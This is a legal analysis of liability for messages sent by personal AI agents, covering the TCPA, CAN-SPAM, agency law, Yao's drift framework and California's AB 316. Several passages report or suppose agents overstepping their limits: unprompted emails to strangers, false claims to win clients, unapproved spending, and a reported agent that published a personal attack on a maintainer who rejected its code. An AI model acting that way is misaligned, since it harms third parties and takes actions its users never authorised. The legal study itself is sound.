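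The developer's defense is that CAN-SPAM excludes "routine conveyance", which means transmitting, routing, relaying, handling or storing an email through an automatic technical process. The exclusion applies only if "another person has identified the recipients or provided the recipient addresses". The agent found the addresses for the introduction emails, so a developer that hosts the agent can't easily claim that somebody else did. If the designer had pasted in a list of 200 addresses, the developer would have a better case, but its software would still have written the emails, and writing isn't one of the excluded activities.

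The exclusion covers an ordinary email host because someone else chose the recipients, whether that choice is attributed to the designer or the developer. It is less certain to cover a company like Meta when the company's own agent sends a commercial message through its own messaging service. If the agent's choices count as Meta's, no other person has identified the recipients.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

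The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision about Power Ventures is the closest precedent for a personal agent that writes to people through its user's account. Power ran a website where people could use several social networks at once. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought 100 friends to the site. A user who clicked "Yes, I do!" allowed Power's software to create an event, photo or status update on the user's Facebook profile. When the software created an event, Facebook's system invited the user's friends, often with an automatic email that named Facebook as the sender. More than 60,000 of these emails went out.

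Facebook's CAN-SPAM claim about the headers failed, as noted earlier, because Power, its users and Facebook had all initiated the emails. The users had agreed to share the promotion, Power had used their permission to create the events, and Facebook had generated the emails and sent them. (Power lost on a separate claim, because it kept using Facebook after the company had told it to stop.)

If one click on a promotion made Power's users initiators, then the designer who asked for clients surely is too. The decision also weakens developers' position, since Power's software did roughly what an agent does when it acts through somebody's account. However, Power was promoting itself, whereas most agents' emails promote the user. There is also some reason to doubt that a court would apply the reasoning as broadly to impose liability. Finding many initiators defeated a claim against Power about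 false headers, and a judge might examine the definition more closely before using it to make a bystander pay.

Under CAN-SPAM, the "sender" of an email is an initiator whose own product, service or website the email promotes. The rules on headers, subject lines and footers apply to every initiator, but an opt-out applies only to the sender and people acting for it. The designer is the sender of the introduction emails. The developer isn't, even if it initiates them, so a bakery that opts out of one designer's emails can still receive emails from another designer who uses the same developer's agent.

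A developer that is an initiator would also become a sender if it added a line such as "Written by my AI assistant. Get yours free," because the email would then promote its product too. If the bakery opted out of the developer's messages, the developer would have to keep that advertisement out of every user's emails to the bakery. An FTC rule lets businesses that advertise in the same email designate one of them as the only sender. That business has to appear in the "from" line, and the email has to meet the main requirements, including a postal address and an opt-out notice, both of which the introduction emails probably lack.

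Even a developer that isn't a sender breaks the law under the U.S. Code if it helps a sender choose addresses while knowing that the recipient has opted out, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knows. A developer could therefore be liable if its agent reads an opt-out and later selects the same address, but a court would first have to decide whether information the software received counts as the company's knowledge.

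### Calls made on someone's behalf

The FCC's 2013 ruling also let recipients hold a company liable for calls it didn't initiate. A person can sue over do-not-call violations if the calls were made "by or on behalf of" the same entity. The FTC wanted this phrase to cover any call that benefits a seller. The FCC decided that, under its existing rules, a seller is liable for an outside telemarketer's calls only under agency law. Agency law makes the seller liable if the telemarketer acted under the seller's control, if people reasonably believed that it had the seller's authority, or if the seller knowingly accepted the benefits of the calls. The FCC applied the same principles to robocalls, although Congress didn't use "on behalf of" in the robocall provision.

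The FCC's main reason was that telemarketers are often abroad, impossible to identify or unable to pay, and the seller is in the best position to supervise them. A contract that forbids unlawful calls doesn't by itself protect the seller. DISH challenged the ruling, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in 2014. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's note on the decision, *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA*, the ruling was only guidance and judges don't have to follow it.

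This arrangement doesn't apply directly to the restaurant calls, with the user in the seller's place and the agent in the telemarketer's. Vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's violation, and the FCC assumed that the telemarketer was a person who had broken the law. Software can't violate the TCPA. Unless the developer counts as the caller, there is no violation for which the user could be vicariously liable, so the user is liable directly or not at all. A court could avoid this result only by treating the software itself as an agent in the legal sense.

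The FCC's practical reason favors treating the developer as the sender in any case. A user can't test the agent in many situations, but the developer can add one check for mobile numbers and protect everyone its users call. So far, though, the FCC has used this reason only against businesses that get others to sell for them, not against companies that supply the callers' equipment.

### A lawsuit against OpenAI

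In December 2025 a Virginia consumer, William Lowry, was suing OpenAI and Twilio, which provides phone numbers and messaging software to businesses. *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts* (National Law Review, 2025), written by a law firm that follows Telephone Consumer Protection Act cases, reports that Fresh Start Group texted him from Twilio numbers. Lowry argues that OpenAI is directly liable because its system generated the messages. He also proposes to represent everyone in the United States who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if their number was on the do-not-call registry and they hadn't consented to OpenAI sending it.

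The article puts the theoretical damages at over a trillion dollars. That figure rests on a guess about the number of messages, and the author expects that no court would accept a group that large. *Lowry* is about a business that used OpenAI's technology for marketing, not a personal agent, but it is relevant because it tests whether a model provider can be the initiator. No court seems to have ruled on that yet.

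Lowry's hardest task will be to show that OpenAI initiated the texts. Fresh Start presumably decided to send them and chose the recipients, and it used Twilio's numbers. If OpenAI only supplied wording on request, it had less control than TextMe, which wrote and sent the invitations. Lowry's best route is to prove that OpenAI knew what was happening. The FCC said in 2015 that a platform may count as an initiator if it knowingly lets clients use it for unlawful calls, and gave the example of a platform that continues to do so after a warning from FCC staff. A general awareness that some customers must be breaking the law falls far short of that knowledge.

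Lowry also has to persuade the court that a text is a "telephone call" under the do-not-call rules. The Seventh Circuit ruled in *Steidinger* that it isn't, as did a federal judge in Georgia in February 2026, in a case against 1800Flowers (Hogan Lovells, *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims*, 2026). An Arizona court ruled in April that it is, in a case brought by a man who says he received 350 marketing texts (Orrick, *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text messages*, 2026). He sued both a chain of convenience stores and the marketing company that worked with it, so suing the technology supplier along with the seller is not new, but Lowry is trying to go one supplier further back.

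When fifty designers' personal agents each text a bakery owner once, the owner has no do-not-call claim, because no single entity has texted twice. If his theory succeeded and the company behind all fifty agents were the initiator, the owner would have received fifty texts from one entity.

### When the agent chooses everything

The difficulty with agents can be set out as an argument:

1. The initiator of a message is whoever chooses its recipient, its content and the moment of sending.
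2. A personal AI agent chooses all three.
3. An agent isn't a person, so it can't be the initiator in law.
4. Therefore the initiator is the user, for having set the goal, or the developer, as with Glide, or nobody.

The opening premise, which comes from what the FCC said about YouMail, is too strict. Neither TextMe's nor Life360's users wrote their invitations. Life360's users also didn't know when the invitations would go out, and the app had picked some of the recipients. The FCC and Judge Henderson still held that the users were the makers of the messages, because they had knowingly triggered them to people they could have left out. The decision to contact a stranger seems to be what matters, and choosing the recipient, content and moment is good evidence of that decision.

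How much the agent decides varies from case to case. In the restaurant calls, the user decided on the purpose, the evening and the kind of business to call, and the agent only filled in the details. The agent chose almost everything about the unprompted email.

The FCC's YouMail ruling is the best support for treating the user as the initiator. Users of the YouMail app set a rule once, and the app then texted people they couldn't have named in advance, without checking with the user each time. A standing instruction to an agent works in much the same way. However, the app texted only people who had just phoned the user, and the FCC relied heavily on that. In its DISH ruling, the FCC also refused to treat someone as a call's initiator merely because the call wouldn't have happened without them. A user who gives an agent a goal as vague as "help me earn more" may have no closer connection than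 that to the messages it sends. The connection is much stronger if the goal plainly involves contacting a recognizable kind of person.

Glide's texts advertised Glide, and it had decided in advance that every contact would get one. The developer of a general-purpose agent has decided nothing about any particular recipient, which weakens the comparison. But the FCC's test doesn't require the initiator to benefit. In clearing YouMail, the FCC also noted that the company didn't do things like "pre-setting options in the app, that physically cause auto-replies to be sent". A developer that switches on a regular check by default, and lets the agent send messages during it, comes close to doing that.

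That leaves the possibility that nobody is the initiator. This may be the right reading of laws that apply to a person who makes a call, when no person decided to make one, even though it looks like a loophole. The best objection is that the TCPA's ban on robocalls doesn't require the caller to have intended anything, so a court could consider only whose equipment placed the call.

The table shows the likely result for a phone call or text under the FCC's test, assuming the developer runs the agent on its own servers. No court has yet applied the test to a personal agent.

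| What the user did | Is the user an initiator? | Is the developer an initiator? |
|---|---|---|
| Named the recipient and approved the wording | Yes, like TextMe's users | No |
| Described a kind of recipient and approved the agent's list | Yes, like Life360's users | Probably not |
| Described a kind of recipient and approved nothing | Probably | Possibly |
| Set a goal that didn't clearly involve contacting anyone | Probably not, like After School's users | Probably |
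| Gave the agent access to an account and no relevant instruction | No | Probably, like Glide |

### The four test cases

In the restaurant calls, the user is an initiator whether the instruction was "call these 12 restaurants" or "get me a table for Friday". Judge Henderson thought it made no difference that Life360's users didn't know their invitations would be sent as texts. By that reasoning, a user who expected the agent to book online would still be an initiator of its phone calls.

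The developer of the agent that made those calls has a good argument that the diner was the one who legally made them. The FCC treated prisoners as the makers of their calls, even though the phone company connected each call and its recorded voice spoke first. The argument isn't conclusive, because the prisoners did the rest of the talking themselves, while the diner never speaks on the calls. A court could reasonably find that the diner and the developer both made them. That would hardly change the diner's position, but it would expose the developer to claims over every such call made by its users' agents.

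CAN-SPAM treats the designer as an initiator of the introduction emails whether or not the designer approves them. But approval does change what the designer knows. A designer who taps "send all" after seeing 200 subject lines can't easily deny knowing that some were misleading. Approval matters more if the agent sends texts instead, because it would make the designer clearly the initiator and give the developer a reason to say that it only supplied the tool.

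The unprompted email isn't commercial, so neither statute applies to it. But suppose the agent had instead phoned the stranger's mobile in a synthetic voice during its scheduled check. If the user had tapped to approve the call, the user initiated it. If the user had chosen "Allow Always" some weeks earlier, who initiated the call should depend on what the user was allowing. Permission to answer buyers covers answers to buyers. General permission to use the phone is more like the access to contacts that Glide's users gave, and Glide was responsible for how it used that access.

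The result would probably be different for OpenClaw running on the user's own computer. Its contributors may have set the schedule, but they don't operate anything, and the user installed the software and left the schedule on. If a court wanted to find an initiator, the user would be the only candidate. The initiator of the same call could therefore be the developer or the user, depending on whose computers ran the agent, which is hard to justify to the person who answered it.

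The runaway texts are the case most likely to have no initiator. The user connected the agent for an everyday task, and neither the user nor the developer decided that anyone should get a text. The TCPA probably doesn't cover those texts, but it would cover 500 synthetic-voice calls to mobiles. In that case, a court would have to choose between the person whose phone made the calls and the company whose software was faulty.

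Whether the user or the developer counts as the initiator also affects whether recipients have consented. In the 2015 order, the FCC rejected Glide's argument that people in a user's contact list could be presumed to have agreed to its texts. Friends who gave the user their numbers have arguably consented to the user's calls, but not to the developer's. If the developer is the initiator, the calls to those friends are unlawful too.

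## Whether a user answers for an AI agent under agency law

Agency law determines when one person's acts count as another's. If its rules applied to AI agents, a user might have to answer for a promise or a false statement in a message they never saw, even where the robocall and spam statutes don't apply. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a nonbinding summary of judge-made law written by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers.

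According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A lawyer who negotiates for a client and an employee who orders supplies for a shop are both legal agents in this sense.

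### Why software isn't a legal agent

The user of a personal AI agent fits the principal's half of this definition because they want the software to act for them and can instruct it or switch it off. But the software can't agree to anything, and the Restatement requires an agent to be a person. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

These requirements matter in practice because, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agency law controls legal agents largely through penalties. An employee who exceeds her authority may have to bear the cost, and one who hides that she is buying for somebody else can become personally liable for the price. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software. An AI agent also can't pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes.

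A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, as legislatures have done with companies. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who considers this neither necessary nor sufficient. She observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. If the agent were a legal person but had no money, someone harmed by its message would be worse off than if it had no legal personality, because the user could blame the agent.

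An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that sufficiently sophisticated programs should nevertheless count as legal agents, to protect the people who use them and deal with them. Users would benefit because a principal generally answers only for an agent's acts within certain limits, whereas it is hard to say where a user's responsibility for a mere tool would end. Recipients would get well-developed rules about what they may assume. But a court could borrow those rules without giving software any new legal status.

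Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also wants to adapt agency law, though she thinks it can't yet deal with "shadow principals". A human assistant usually takes orders from one employer, while an AI agent's behavior also depends on the model provider's training and the developer's built-in instructions. The Restatement allows two principals to share an agent, but that wouldn't easily make the developer a principal for the introduction emails, because the agent writes them on the designer's behalf, not the developer's.

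### What the user authorized

A legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The recipient's beliefs do not affect actual authority. It is doubtful that software has beliefs in this sense, so a court that borrowed the rule for AI agents would have to ask what a reasonable assistant would have concluded from the same instructions.

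An agent's authority extends beyond explicit instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss asks an assistant one afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The boss didn't name a courier, and the choice was probably reasonable given the urgency, so the assistant had implied authority to make it. A principal who gives an agent more discretion has to accept a wider range of reasonable choices, including ones the principal later regrets.

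Under this test, a designer who tells an AI agent to "find me clients" authorizes it to write to bakeries that might need a designer, but not to falsely claim that the designer once worked for a famous hotel, because a reasonable assistant wouldn't assume that the designer wanted to lie.

Actual authority also ends when the agent should realize that the principal would no longer agree. If the designer's calendar shows a full-time job starting in June, a human assistant who was still looking for clients in July would probably have no authority. An AI agent might read the same calendar and keep looking for clients. The principal's death also ends authority, but only once the agent knows about it, so in theory an AI agent that nobody switches off could keep writing with authority for a user who has died.

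Permission to send mail is weaker evidence of authorization than an instruction to send it. A firm that gives a new assistant access to its mailroom has enabled her to write to strangers but hasn't asked her to. The same is true of a user who connects an email account to an AI agent for another purpose and never mentions outreach.

### What the recipient could reasonably believe

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act they privately forbade. The doctrine applies when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. For example, a company that lets an employee use the title "purchasing manager" may have to honor the orders she places with suppliers, even if it told her not to place any.

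Messages from the user's own account fit this rule awkwardly, because the recipient believes that the user is writing, not an authorized agent. A court would probably still protect someone who relied on such a message, since people have at least as much reason to trust a message they think the user wrote as one they think an agent wrote. The belief is also traceable to the user, who connected the agent to the account, as it wouldn't be if a hacker had broken in.

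An AI agent might instead write from a separate address as "Emma" and never mention the user. If Emma were human, she would be personally bound by any contract she made, because the other party had nobody else to rely on. If Emma is software, the recipient has to find the user. Riedl and Desai (2025) call this the disclosure problem in *AI Agents and the Law* and want developers to train AI agents to reveal whom they are acting for.

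Under a related US rule, estoppel, a person can be liable to a third party even if they never suggested that anyone had authority to act for them. The third party must have reasonably believed that a transaction was on the person's behalf and been left worse off by acting on that belief. The person must also have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. The man who traveled to Matt Robb's door to buy a keyboard would have an arguable claim, though Robb lives in Toronto and the man's only loss was a wasted trip.

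Apparent authority and estoppel won't help most people who get unsolicited messages, because these doctrines protect people who act in reliance on a message, not those who find it annoying and delete it.

A user can also ratify an AI agent's unauthorized act afterward if the user knows the important facts and shows acceptance, for example by keeping the benefit. The act then takes effect as if the user had authorized it, regardless of what the recipient believed when the message arrived. For example, if a designer's agent promises a bakery three logo drafts for $200 without authority, and the designer learns of the promise and takes the money, the designer must deliver all three drafts.

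Ratification requires knowledge, so a user who never opens the sent folder generally does not ratify the agent's messages. This gives users a slight incentive not to check. Silence after reading a message is harder to judge. A user who finds an unprompted email and leaves it in the folder probably hasn't ratified it, but probably has if they answer the stranger's reply as if they had written the email themselves.

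### Vicarious liability

So far, the question has mostly been whether an agent's promise binds the user. A separate rule covers wrongs such as defamation, and it makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment. According to the American Law Institute, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, how the work is done. The work can be unpaid, so a private person can be an employer in this sense. An act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

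This rule, applied to software by analogy, is the strictest for users. A user would be liable if they could have told the AI agent how to do the work and the agent was carrying out the user's business, even if the user hadn't approved the message or been careless. The recipient's beliefs usually don't matter, but they do when a principal is held liable for a false statement that a legal agent made with apparent authority.

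But agency law only transfers responsibility for wrongs, and it doesn't make an unwanted email unlawful. Since software can't commit a wrong, a court would have to ask whether a human who sent the same message would have committed one. If an AI agent tells 200 bakeries that a rival designer steals deposits, the rival probably has a claim, because a human who said the same would probably have committed a wrong. The bakeries would have no claim under agency law if the agent only sent them polite introductions.

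### The agent as a tool

The simplest way to avoid these analogies is to treat the AI agent as a tool and its messages as the user's own. US contract law already largely does this through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the drafters understood to include the output of a program the person uses. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

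The drafters reasoned that a tool has no will of its own, so its user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt the law if such programs appeared.

The act covers only business, commercial or government dealings between parties who have both agreed to deal electronically. It probably covers a bakery's acceptance of the designer's emailed offer, but not an unsolicited private email to a stranger.

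The best-known case on whether a company can blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It replied that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy page, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

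Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

*Moffatt* supports the tool view less than its fame suggests. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He didn't hold the airline automatically responsible for whatever the chatbot wrote. A stranger who gets an unsolicited email has no such relationship with the user. Air Canada had also put the chatbot on its own website for its customers. Someone who signs up for Muse has far less ability to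 test the software, and Meta resembles the airline at least as closely as the user does.

Calling the AI agent a tool doesn't settle who is liable for harm, because people aren't normally liable for everything their tools do. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, for example, usually isn't at fault. Treating the agent as a tool works well for promises, since somebody has to be bound by them, but liability for wrongs still depends mostly on whether the user or the developer was careless.

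### Borrowed rules and several responsible people

Desai and Riedl think courts and developers can learn from agency law "only by analogy". They use agency law mainly as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Instructions to an AI agent, like instructions to an employee, are always incomplete, so the software needs sensible limits on what it infers. The software should also be loyal to its user. In Riedl and Desai's example, an AI agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 but buys at the higher price because its developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the buyer.

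Kolt (2026) also finds agency law useful for identifying problems, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl answer that software is in some ways easier to control than people. For example, an AI agent can't buy blueberries unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can set conditions or refuse.

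That answer works well for shopping but poorly for outreach, because almost anyone can email a person without that person's cooperation. A court also can't determine from a list of design goals who should pay when a developer fails to meet them.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) focus on who should be treated as having sent a message and intended it. They argue that legal intent has never been only a matter of someone's actual mental state, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. The law could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to its developers, its users, the businesses that deploy it or those that build it into other products. As Jones Walker explains, this approach leaves aside whether the software is a legal person. Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution serves the practical purpose of personhood without giving software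 any moral standing.

This approach could matter for the introduction emails, because damages for a misleading subject line under CAN-SPAM depend on what the defendant knew. The designer didn't know that an email began "Following up on our conversation", while the AI agent's records showed there had been no conversation. A court could attribute that information to the designer, for whom the agent was working, or to the developer, whose training may have made the phrase likely. Accepting that several people can be responsible is more realistic than calling the agent a tool, but it doesn't settle which of them is responsible.

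Courts elsewhere have little guidance either. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that a group of English lawyers and academics published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. A Singapore government agency published a discussion paper in May but reached no firm conclusions.

### Yao's framework

Yao offers the most detailed method for deciding whether the user or the developer is responsible. It is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which two people act together when both intend to do the thing jointly, their plans fit together, each responds to what the other does, neither gives up while the other continues, and both know all this. Yao thinks AI agents only seem to meet these conditions, and looks for the point at which the agent stopped following the plan it seemed to share with the user.

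The framework distinguishes three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a text editor, and ordinary product law applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** One side sets the direction and the other carries it out. Usually the user sets a goal and the AI agent works out how to reach it. Sometimes a person follows the AI's advice, as when lawyers filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented.
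- **Autonomous drift.** The AI agent changes its own subgoals or takes steps without checking with the user, and ends up outside any plan the user endorsed.

One incident can involve more than one type, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. They would use the AI agent's log to answer four questions:

1. Had a human set a goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
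3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, because it was irreversible, affected a third party, had legal consequences or lay outside the user's ordinary environment?

A harmful step is collaborative planning if it can be traced back to the user's goal, even if the user never authorized that method. It is drift if it can't be traced back to that goal, or if the AI agent was pursuing a new final aim. Crossing a high-risk boundary means the agent should have asked first, but doesn't by itself determine whether the step was collaborative planning or drift.

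Yao matches each category to rules about people. An AI agent that chooses its own means resembles an independent contractor, such as a builder who agrees to produce a result and decides how. A client generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Drift resembles a "frolic". An employer remains liable for an accident if a delivery driver makes a minor detour for coffee, but isn't vicariously liable if the driver goes on a frolic, such as taking the van on a weekend trip. When a person acts on an AI's advice, Yao compares the AI to a consultant. The person must check the advice, but the developer becomes responsible if the product hid how uncertain the advice was.

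In the Davos case, the log would probably show that the AI agent agreed to the sponsorship to get its user into the event, which would make this collaborative planning. A general request for meetings or a speaking slot shouldn't authorize a five-figure payment, so Yao wouldn't hold the user automatically responsible. The developer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without spending limits or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts would share the fault. Whether the organizers could have enforced the deal is a separate question, because a contractor with apparent authority can bind a client.

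In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains a software project reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him in response to his rejecting its code. This is the closest case to a harmful message that Yao discusses. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and hadn't reviewed the post. Yao treats the assignment as collaborative planning and the attack as close to drift. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

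Yao proposes a four-part "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. The AI agent must describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it. It must show the source and reliability of its advice. During long tasks, it must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer must keep records that reveal any tampering, and if they are missing, a court may assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

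A literal reading of the confirmation requirement would make the designer approve each of the 200 emails, because every email to a stranger affects a third party and can't be unsent. Yao lets a user who understands the risk turn off some confirmations, but that makes sense mainly when the user bears the risk. Here the confirmations protect the bakeries, so the designer can't waive them.

### When the agent drifts

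Yao argues that when an AI agent drifts, the developer's strict product liability replaces the user's vicarious liability. The main example is an AI companion that drifts, without any instruction, toward encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user is the victim there, so it obviously makes sense not to blame them, but it is much less clear that a user should escape liability when the drifting agent harms a stranger.

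The comparison with a frolic is also weaker than it looks. The Restatement's rule depends on the employee having purposes of his own, as the driver on a weekend trip does. An AI agent that writes to a stranger about its user's affairs is normally still acting to serve the user, however badly. The user would probably remain liable under the rule for employees, but the same email could count as drift under Yao's four questions simply because no human goal led to it.

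Even a real frolic removes only vicarious liability. An employer who gave the van keys to a known drunk can still be liable for that decision. Similarly, a user who saw an AI agent email strangers and left it running may be at fault for doing so, whether or not its later emails count as a frolic.

Another problem with the independent contractor comparison is that an AI agent has no assets. Excusing the client is tolerable when the contractor is a builder, because a neighbor whose wall collapses can sue the builder, who may well have insurance. If the contractor is software, the same rule protects the user, but the recipient of the message can't sue the software instead. Yao turns to the developer, comparing it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools, but a shop that sells a builder a sound hammer isn't normally liable for how he uses it. The recipient would have to prove a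 separate ground for holding the developer liable.

The analogy works better if the developer is the contractor. A designer who pays a company to run an AI agent on the company's servers has hired a business to do outreach, and that business can pay damages. The analogy doesn't work when the designer runs OpenClaw on their own computer, because they haven't hired a business and are using code that volunteers published.

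The control test is uncertain too. Yao considers the AI agent a contractor because the user didn't choose the contacts or the wording. But the Restatement defines an employee by the principal's *right* to control the work, and a user can usually tell an AI agent whom to write to, what to say and when to stop, which looks more like employment. A developer could answer that the user doesn't control the model's training or its built-in limits, and often doesn't know what they are.

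Yao acknowledges that the framework identifies who should be liable but not how victims get their money when that person can't pay. Mandatory insurance or a compensation fund might be better for that, and car insurance offers a precedent. According to the think tank interface, UK law shields the user of a self-driving car from blame for how it drives and moves responsibility toward the manufacturer. British cars must still be insured, and an injured pedestrian can claim from the insurer. Nobody has to insure a personal AI agent, though insurers have begun selling AI liability cover to small businesses.

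### California's AB 316

California has limited one defense that users could raise under any of these theories. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone, so it covers users as well as companies. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

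In its analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, and gave *Moffatt* as an example of someone trying it. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about causation and other people's fault. The California Legislature (2025) responded in September by amending the bill to specify which defenses and evidence remain available. A defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more to blame.

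AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. A recipient still has to prove every element of an existing claim, including that the message caused a harm that the law compensates. AB 316 also doesn't divide responsibility between a user and a developer. The designer can argue that the developer's defaults were reckless, and the developer can argue that the designer ignored its warnings.

The law also raises a doubt about Yao's treatment of drift. A user who says "my agent was on a frolic" comes very close to saying that it acted autonomously, which the law doesn't allow as a defense. The user's lawyer would reply that the frolic argument isn't a defense, because the recipient has to prove that the agent was acting within its role before vicarious liability can arise. That is a reasonable reading of the text, and no reported decision seems to have tested it. But if courts accepted it, users could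 often avoid the ban by describing autonomous action as a frolic.

### The introduction emails and the unprompted email

The designer is mostly responsible for the introduction emails under any of these theories. The designer asked for clients, so the AI agent had implied authority to approach them. If the agent offers a bakery a new menu for $300 and the bakery accepts, the designer is probably bound, even if the usual price is $600, because the bakery saw an ordinary quote from the designer's address. The result could be different at $3, because the bakery should suspect a mistake.

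A false statement is harder to attribute. Suppose the AI agent claims that the designer has worked for a famous hotel, and a bakery pays a deposit because of it. The designer never authorized the lie, and Yao would probably call it a contractor's wrongful method and hold the developer responsible. The rule for employees would make the designer responsible, because the agent told the lie to win the designer work. That result seems better because the designer stood to gain from the deposit, the bakery knows who the designer is, and the designer can try to recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. At the very least, a designer who learns of the lie and keeps the deposit has probably ratified the deal.

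Attributing the unprompted email to the user may make little difference. Giving an AI agent the power to send mail doesn't clearly authorize this message, since the user never expressed a wish to contact anyone. But the recipient sees a normal email from the user's address and has every reason to think the user wrote it. By analogy with an employee, the agent was also trying to serve the user. A court could quite easily treat the email as the user's own, but the user would owe the recipient nothing if it is polite and accurate.

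The answer changes if the recipient acts on the message. Suppose that on Sunday an AI agent finds a message about a leaking roof and emails a roofer the user does not know, asking him to come on Tuesday. The roofer turns down another job, but when he arrives, the user sends him away. If the user did not know about the email, the roofer has to show that it legally counts as the user's, or that the user was careless to let the agent send email unchecked. He has a much stronger claim if the user saw the email on Monday and did not cancel.

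## Negligence, defective design and consumer-protection law

The robocall and spam laws don't cover the runaway texts or the unprompted email, so the recipients would have to rely on tort law, the general and mostly judge-made law of civil wrongs. Tort law normally requires a person to prove a kind of harm that courts compensate. Annoyance alone rarely qualifies, so even a very careless sender may owe nothing.

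Statutes such as the TCPA avoid this problem by fixing a sum in damages for each violation. In *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that a single unwanted text is enough of an injury to bring a TCPA claim in federal court. But Congress had created that claim, and without a statute, a recipient of the same text would have to prove the elements of an existing tort.

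### Intel v. Hamidi

The best-known attempt to do this for email failed. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to Intel employees over 21 months, criticizing the company's treatment of its staff. Each went to thousands of addresses, and as many as 35,000 by his own organization's count. By his account, the addresses came from an Intel directory sent to him anonymously. He offered to take people off the list and did so for those who asked. Intel demanded in March 1998 that he stop, but he sent another mass email that September. He also evaded the company's filters by using different computers.

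Intel sued Hamidi for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property from interference. It dropped its demand for damages and sought only an order to stop the emails. Two lower courts sided with Intel, but the California Supreme Court reversed them in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), by four votes to three according to Samson's *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*.

The majority in *Intel v. Hamidi* held that trespass to chattels requires an injury to the property or to the owner's use of it. Hamidi's emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. Intel lost working time when employees read the emails and technicians tried to block them, but the court reasoned that this didn't injure the computers any more than an unpleasant letter injures a mailbox. Intel asked for a court order instead of money, but it still had to show actual or threatened harm.

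According to the law firm Littler, one dissenting judge compared Hamidi to someone who enters a private mailroom, takes over the mail cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks. The comparison has some force because Intel owned the system and had told him to stop. But if unwelcome contact were enough for trespass, anyone who sent a second email after a refusal could be liable, whatever the email was about.

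A claim by a bakery that gets one of the introduction emails would fail too, since 35,000 addresses and a written demand to stop weren't enough. A carrier has a stronger claim, because the court left intact earlier rulings that let internet providers sue spammers when the volume of messages overburdened their machines. The court also noted that some judges, in cases about programs that copy data from websites, had considered what would happen if many others did the same. A carrier could use that reasoning against a developer whose agents together send millions of messages. It is much less useful to a recipient, whose phone can easily handle the few that reach it.

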